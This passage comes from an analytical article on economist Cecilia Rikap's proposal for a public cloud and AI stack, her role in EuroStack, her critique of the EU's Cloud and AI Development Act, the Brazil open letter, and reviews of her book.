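Public data centres would be the base. The white paper proposes, ideally, a United Nations agency like those for post and telecommunications, with regional projects in the meantime. In 2026 Rikap suggested starting with state-owned telecommunications and software companies in Brazil, Uruguay, Vietnam and parts of Europe. Uruguay's ANTEL built much of the country's internet infrastructure, and the governing party wants it to store public data as well. ANTEL is good evidence that a state can run digital infrastructure,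 but AI data centres need expensive processors that a fibre network does not. Rikap proposes that European institutions buy chips together, which might get them a better price but would leave them dependent on Nvidia and TSMC.

She calls the cost of the whole plan "substantial" without giving a figure. She would reduce it by sharing it among countries and starting with one sector, such as health care or education. Starting small is sensible, but sharing the cost may slow the project, because several governments would have to agree on sites, budgets and rules before buying anything.

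Rikap argues that the data centres would not be enough, because the big clouds are also marketplaces. She raises this objection to the European Commission's AI factories, which give researchers and companies access to supercomputers for AI. A start-up could train its model there but would still go to Amazon, Microsoft or Google to sell it. She exaggerates when she applies this to DeepSeek, which also reached users through its own app. Her argument is more convincing for business software, since customers want new tools to work with the data they already keep in a cloud.

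Rikap argues that Gaia-X, a European project to connect independent cloud providers under common rules, requires more skill from users than renting everything in one place. She therefore wants a public marketplace that is as convenient as renting in one place and has a single set of rules. Companies could sell services there, and others could share them for free. Such a marketplace would be hard to start because neither buyers nor sellers will join without the other.

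Her solution to this is public procurement. Rikap and colleagues want governments to buy all their digital services through the stack and end existing contracts with Big Tech as soon as the law allows. She made a related point in Geneva in November 2026, stressing that public infrastructure must leave the monopolies' clouds, according to WOZ's *Digitalisierung* (2026). Guaranteed demand would attract sellers, but hospitals and schools would have to use the stack even if it was worse than what they had. Rikap would let private companies compete to offer applications, which helps with the quality of that layer, but the providers of the layers underneath would have a captive customer and less reason to improve.

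Those layers would include open foundation models, search engines, online marketplaces and social media, which Rikap wants to treat as public utilities. A new research agency would develop the models and the basic software. Her examples are CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and INRIA, France's public institute for computer science, but she would add social scientists and regular consultation with users such as hospitals. The white paper proposes offering computing power, data and a public purpose to attract researchers back from Big Tech, but does not mention matching their salaries.

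Such an agency could easily fall behind the most advanced models because, unlike CERN, it would have commercial rivals releasing better products every few months. Rikap replies that the aim is to solve social problems, not to win a race, and that smaller models that use fewer resources are often the better choice. Being a year behind may not matter much for a tool that summarises medical notes. It would matter more in cybersecurity, where attackers can use the best models they can get. The agency could reduce the gap by adapting models that others have released for download. Rikap warns that Chinese technology would reproduce the same dependence. With downloaded models the dependence would be smaller, because the developer cannot switch them off, but the agency would still need others to produce the next version.

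Rikap suggests paying for part of this with taxes on digital services and on the data that platforms collect for free. In 2026 she added a tax linked to the electricity and water that data centres use. One of her examples, a digital services tax in the province of Buenos Aires, raised only $14.5 million between 2021 and 2024. Europe could raise far more, but Trump has threatened tariffs over this kind of tax. Rikap wants like-minded governments to act together, which would at least prevent the US from singling out one of them.

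### Who would govern it

A public cloud could give governments new ways to watch their citizens. To reduce this risk, Rikap proposes a publicly funded but autonomous governing body, with representatives of governments, the research agency, trade unions and independent civil society groups. Members would leave at different times to keep the body stable and let experienced members pass on what they know. Rikap and colleagues also want an enforceable international agreement against digital surveillance, and a ban on AI in some sensitive decisions, such as who qualifies for social support.

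These safeguards depend heavily on governments keeping their promises. The white paper also rejects the idea that Western governments may choose which states can pursue digital sovereignty, so some members of an international stack might not be democracies. Rikap's other proposals would bring more data together, including anonymised health records and everything that contractors collect while providing public services. She wants people's permission for some of this, but encryption keys that only users hold would protect them better if a government broke its word. Snowden's leaks showed that the present system has the same problem, so the risk is a reason to design a public cloud carefully, not to leave everything with the companies.

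Rafael Grohmann, a media scholar at the University of Toronto who contributed to the white paper, has argued that workers and social movements should build digital sovereignty from below. He has studied the technology group of Brazil's Homeless Workers' Movement, whose members make their own digital tools, including a chatbot that connects workers with customers. People who build and run a tool can change it, which gives them much more control than a seat on the governing body of a large public cloud would. A new government may also want to take that seat away.

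Rikap argues that decentralised projects in general stay small or end up inside Big Tech's systems. She points to Pix, the Brazilian central bank's popular payment system, which Google later built into its wallet. In the 2026 Common Wealth report, she adds that open-source programmers are a small part of society and should not decide alone what technology everyone needs. The Homeless Workers' Movement's chatbot illustrates her point about dependence, since it runs on Meta's WhatsApp. But her plan leaves room for Grohmann's approach. Movements could run their own tools in public data centres if the governing body gave them computing power without deciding what they should build.

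## How her arguments have travelled in policy debates

By December 2026, neither the EU nor Brazil had adopted Rikap's plan for a public stack, but she had taken part in the debate about digital sovereignty in both. Her influence is easy to overstate, because contributing to a policy report or being cited by journalists and campaigners may not persuade officials or change what a government does, and other people can reach similar conclusions independently.

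### EuroStack

Rikap's clearest part in European policy work is her contribution to EuroStack, a plan for Europe to build its own digital infrastructure. *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025) lists her among its contributing experts. According to Open Future's *EuroStack* (2025), the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the report after a cross-party initiative at the European Parliament, and Rikap's institute at UCL supported it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *EuroStack* page puts the plan's cost at about €300 billion over roughly a decade, whereas Rikap has given no figure for her own plan.

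The list of experts shows that Rikap contributed, but not which ideas were hers. Open Future traces the report to an earlier pitch by the economist Cristina Caffarra and a catalogue of European open-source software by Stéfane Fermigier. Francesca Bria, the lead author, also had a post at Rikap's institute, so Rikap's involvement is weak evidence that her ideas had spread beyond her colleagues. Her brief for FEPS, a foundation close to Europe's social democratic parties, contributed to the debate but doesn't show that a government accepted her argument.

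### The Tech Sovereignty Package

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package, which consists of two draft laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with an open-source strategy and a plan for digitalising the energy system. Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026) described it as one of the EU's boldest attempts to depend less on foreign suppliers. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it the "most consequential step" so far in Europe's digital agenda. Rikap and Stan argued instead, in their op-ed that month, that the package would deepen Europe's dependence.

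They focus on the draft Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services for public bodies into four assurance levels. The main conditions in the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) are:

| Level | Providers under foreign control | Staff | Foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eligible | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | No specific limits |
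| 2 | Eligible if they prevent foreign access to data and foreign interference with the service | In the EU | Acceptable with security controls, code audits and a plan for replacing it |
| 3 | Ineligible, unless the Commission makes an exception for their country | EU citizens | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Ineligible | EU citizens | Unacceptable if a foreign company has effective control over its development |

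Rikap and Stan argue that even level 4 leaves room for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because it depends on who controls a provider, not who owns it. In their reading, a subsidiary can qualify if it keeps its data, staff and infrastructure in Europe and is formally separate from its parent, even if the parent still holds shares. "Buy European" would then only mean buying from a company located in Europe.

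The Commission's text does not support this reading for a subsidiary wholly owned by an American company. The Commission wants auditors to trace a provider's shareholders up to the ultimate owners and identify who can appoint its board or veto its strategic decisions. Microsoft could replace the board of a subsidiary it owned, so the subsidiary would very probably fail at level 4. The text has a clause about separating companies in the same group, but it concerns a European parent and its subsidiaries abroad, the reverse of what Rikap and Stan describe.

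They are right that a foreign company could still hold a minority stake. But an ownership test would miss the kind of power Rikap usually writes about, which works through contracts and technology. Bleu, a French company owned by Orange and Capgemini, sells Microsoft's cloud software and would easily pass such a test. The Commission also asks auditors to consider influence through commercial and financial links, and at level 4 it would exclude a service whose software Microsoft effectively controlled. This is close to Rikap's idea of control beyond ownership.

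Their criticism is much stronger at the lower levels. Public bodies would have to buy at least level 1, and would need a higher level only where a risk assessment found that their work mattered for public order. American subsidiaries could qualify for levels 1 and 2, and for level 3 if the Commission made an exception for the United States. The criteria also leave out hardware, so even a level 4 provider could depend entirely on Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies would have more trouble qualifying, because even at level 1 a foreign-controlled provider would have to show that its home country does not make it report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reporting since 2021.

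Rikap and Stan also write that the proposal does not prevent providers from giving foreign governments access to European data, and only requires them to record requests. That is a fair criticism of level 1. From level 2 upwards, however, a foreign-controlled provider has to prevent such access, and the record is only one piece of evidence that auditors can use. The provider must also show that its owner cannot make it enforce foreign sanctions, which was the danger in the case of the ICC prosecutor. An American company may not be able to meet these requirements if a US court orders otherwise, so a lot depends on how sceptical the auditors are.

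### Microsoft's commitments and the public contracts

Rikap and Stan think the proposal fits Microsoft suspiciously well. They compare it with commitments that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, published on 30 April 2025. Smith promised data-centre operations in 16 European countries by 2027 and a board made up only of European nationals to oversee the company's European cloud business. Microsoft also promised to fight suspension orders in court and to give European partners access to back-up copies of its code. It was already publishing reports on governments' requests for customer data.

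These commitments match levels 1 and 2 well, but a board of Europeans would not free a subsidiary from its American owner, as level 4 requires. Rikap and Stan write that the match casts doubt on the Commission's full independence. But Microsoft could have made the same promises by listening to European governments' complaints and guessing which rules would follow. Rikap and Stan do not identify a meeting or a change to the draft through which Microsoft influenced the proposal. Their example of successful lobbying comes from an earlier law. They say that in 2024 the companies managed to keep their data centres' electricity and water use confidential.

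Their count of public contracts is more useful. For a forthcoming project, they identified 3,609 contracts and memorandums of understanding in which EU member states agreed to get cloud or AI technology from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The agreements were worth €10.8 billion in total, an average of about €3 million each, and over two thirds were with Microsoft. The number grew fastest in 2024 and 2025. Major Chinese technology companies had only 144 such agreements.

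A comparison with European providers would have been more informative than the one with Chinese companies. Without it, the figures show that governments buy a lot from the three companies, but not what share of government cloud spending goes to those companies. The count may also miss services that governments buy through resellers. Still, the count points to a serious weakness in the Commission's plan. Governments would decide which public services need level 3 or 4 and would also have to pay for replacing Microsoft, so they have a reason to choose a lower level.

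### Epistemic capture

A lobbyist usually wants a particular clause in a law. Epistemic capture goes further, because officials who share the companies' view of a problem may favour them without being asked. As evidence, Rikap and Stan point out that the draft uses the word "sovereignty" 72 times in 129 pages but mentions reducing reliance on non-European cloud and AI services only four times. They also object to the EU's target that at least 75% of European companies should use AI, cloud services and big data, and to the plan to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity. They think the Commission trusts too easily that innovation will make up for the environmental damage.

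The European Commission largely agrees with Rikap on the facts of Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers. In its reasons for the proposal, it states that European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three companies from outside the EU have more than 70%. The Commission warns that foreign laws may force these companies to hand over data and that a decision made abroad could interrupt their services.

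The European Commission disagrees with Rikap about the remedy. It argues that Europe has too few data centres, which forces European companies to use foreign clouds, and that public purchasing can help smaller European providers grow. It describes its measures as the least intrusive that would work, and it wants to keep the market open to companies from partner countries that meet its conditions.

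The charge of capture is more plausible on AI itself. The Commission treats rapid adoption as necessary for the economy and spends little time on Rikap's question of which technologies Europe should develop and why. But officials may believe that AI is useful because they have seen it work. Rikap and Stan offer no way to tell such a belief from one that results from capture, so almost any official who disagrees with them could count as captured.

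Some of the Commission's measures resemble Rikap's proposals. It wants public bodies to buy cloud services together and to prefer open-source software, and it plans a "EuroCloud" federation through which governments could share spare computing capacity. There is no evidence that the Commission took these ideas from her. The draft leaves out the central part of her plan, since it would not require public bodies to leave the American clouds. It is also not yet law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decide on it together, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) summary.

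### Brazil and international bodies

Rikap's best-known intervention outside Europe is an open letter in support of Brazil. A judge of Brazil's Supreme Court had suspended Elon Musk's social network X on 31 August 2024, after it repeatedly disobeyed court orders to remove certain profiles. DW (2024) reported that the letter came out on 17 September. The original, *Carta Pública Contra o Ataque das Big Techs à Soberania Digital* (2024), or "Public letter against Big Tech's attack on digital sovereignty", has 54 first signatories. They include the economists Daron Acemoglu, Thomas Piketty, Gabriel Zucman and Mariana Mazzucato, and Martín Guzmán, a former Argentine economy minister. Durand, Morozov and Varoufakis, who disagree about technofeudalism, all signed it.

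The signatories called the dispute with Musk an example of a wider effort to stop countries from setting their own digital policies. They demanded that Big Tech stop obstructing Brazil's work on AI, data and cloud services, and asked the Brazilian government to expose any pressure it came under. In the English version, which appears in Progressive International's *Intellectuals from Several Countries Launch Open Letter Against Musk* (2024), they also called for basic international rules for digital services within the United Nations.

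Wikipedia's article on Rikap credits her with coordinating the letter and describes the signatories as 50 prominent economists, citing the El País interview. Many of the signatories were not economists, including the novelist Cory Doctorow, the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and several campaigners. The letter names no coordinator and lists Rikap alphabetically with the other signatories. It is plausible that she organised it, because she and her four fellow lead authors on the December 2024 white paper about a public stack had all signed the letter three months before the paper.

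Critics accused the letter's signatories of defending censorship. Reason (2024), an American libertarian magazine, called "technological sovereignty" a euphemism for government control of online speech. Academics who signed a counter-letter, reproduced in Bet On It's *Against Censorship and Its Academic Supporters*, objected that their colleagues were endorsing state control of public debate. This objection does not refute Rikap's argument about the cloud, since a country can build its own data centres without blocking a social network. But the original signatories invited it by making X their main example. The objection is also relevant to her proposal for public social media platforms, which would need strong protection from the government of the day.

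The letter is evidence that Rikap took part in a campaign, but not that Brazil adopted her ideas. The signatories wrote that President Lula da Silva had already announced the goal of relying less on foreign companies for data, AI and digital infrastructure, so they were supporting an existing policy.

Her work as an adviser is harder to assess. According to Wikipedia, she advised Argentina's health ministry in 2022 and 2023 and is advising the Brazilian government on digital sovereignty. The article cites no official document for the Brazilian role and does not name the ministry she advises or explain what it did with her advice. It also describes her as a frequent contributor and speaker at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), especially on competition policy, citing her OECD profile. Speaking there gives her access to officials from many countries, but it does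 not mean the OECD shares her views.

### A parallel argument from the AI Now Institute

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, makes a similar argument about Europe. In *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, the last part of a series with AI Now, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argue that even when European AI companies succeed, much of the value goes to American AI laboratories and cloud companies, which are both Europe's suppliers and its competitors. They describe the cheap computing power and financial guarantees that these American companies give AI firms as almost a private industrial policy, which is close to Rikap's account of how the cloud giants steer start-ups. Kaltheuner and Saari base their case on Europe's start-ups and investment policy, not on her theory of intellectual monopoly.

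They also add Nvidia and Meta to Rikap's three powerful companies. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), Rikap explained why she leaves Nvidia out. Nvidia controls a chokepoint, the design of advanced chips, but in her view it cannot watch and direct a broad part of the economy as the cloud companies can. She added that Nvidia is now investing in data centres outside the three big clouds to avoid depending on sales to them. She takes this as proof of how important the cloud is, but it is also a reason to doubt that the ruling group will stay at three.

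Kaltheuner and Saari are less certain than Rikap about where the profits will end up. If models that anyone can download become good enough for most purposes, customers may switch between them cheaply. The money would then go to chipmakers and to whoever runs the models at the lowest cost, which today means the big cloud companies. Or AI laboratories could sell products and agents so deeply built into customers' work that they would be too expensive to remove, and Europe would depend on the laboratories as well as the cloud companies. Rikap's argument fits the first outcome better, because in the second the laboratories would have considerable power of their own.

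This uncertainty leads to different advice. Kaltheuner and Saari want European governments to monitor the market closely and make it more open, so that customers can switch providers before they are locked in. Rikap expects less from competition because she considers the cloud a natural monopoly. Rules that make switching easier would be cheaper than a public cloud and could start sooner, but they would give the public little say in which technologies companies develop.

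### Reviews of *The Rulers*

Reviewers of Rikap's book have mostly praised it. *Knowledge predators* (2026), a review by the editor of Critical Takes, a website on corporate power, calls it "deeply-researched, timely and readable". The editor especially values her account of how the cloud companies control smaller organisations they do not own, and supports her idea that a public cloud should begin with health care. The review contains no objections, but it is not a very independent assessment, because Rikap had written for the site the year before.

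Knowledge in these networks also flows out from the cloud giants, so the editor's claim that it flows only to them is too simple. Google had the people and the computing power, but its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and OpenAI built its models on it.

In *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, a review for the London School of Economics, Christiaens credits Rikap's book with explaining Big Tech's power over other businesses, when most recent books on Big Tech are about its power over workers, consumers or governments. Christiaens compares the companies' networks to the Marvel films, which look separate but all belong to Disney. The comparison misses Rikap's main point, because Disney owns Marvel, while she argues that Big Tech controls businesses it doesn't own.

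Jacobin called the book "highly original" and its claim about the three companies' reach "bold". The endorsements Verso uses to promote the book include one from Mazzucato, who founded the institute where Rikap works, and one from Nick Srnicek, who also signed the Brazil letter. Both know the subject well, but their support is little evidence of whether she has convinced people who did not already share her concerns.
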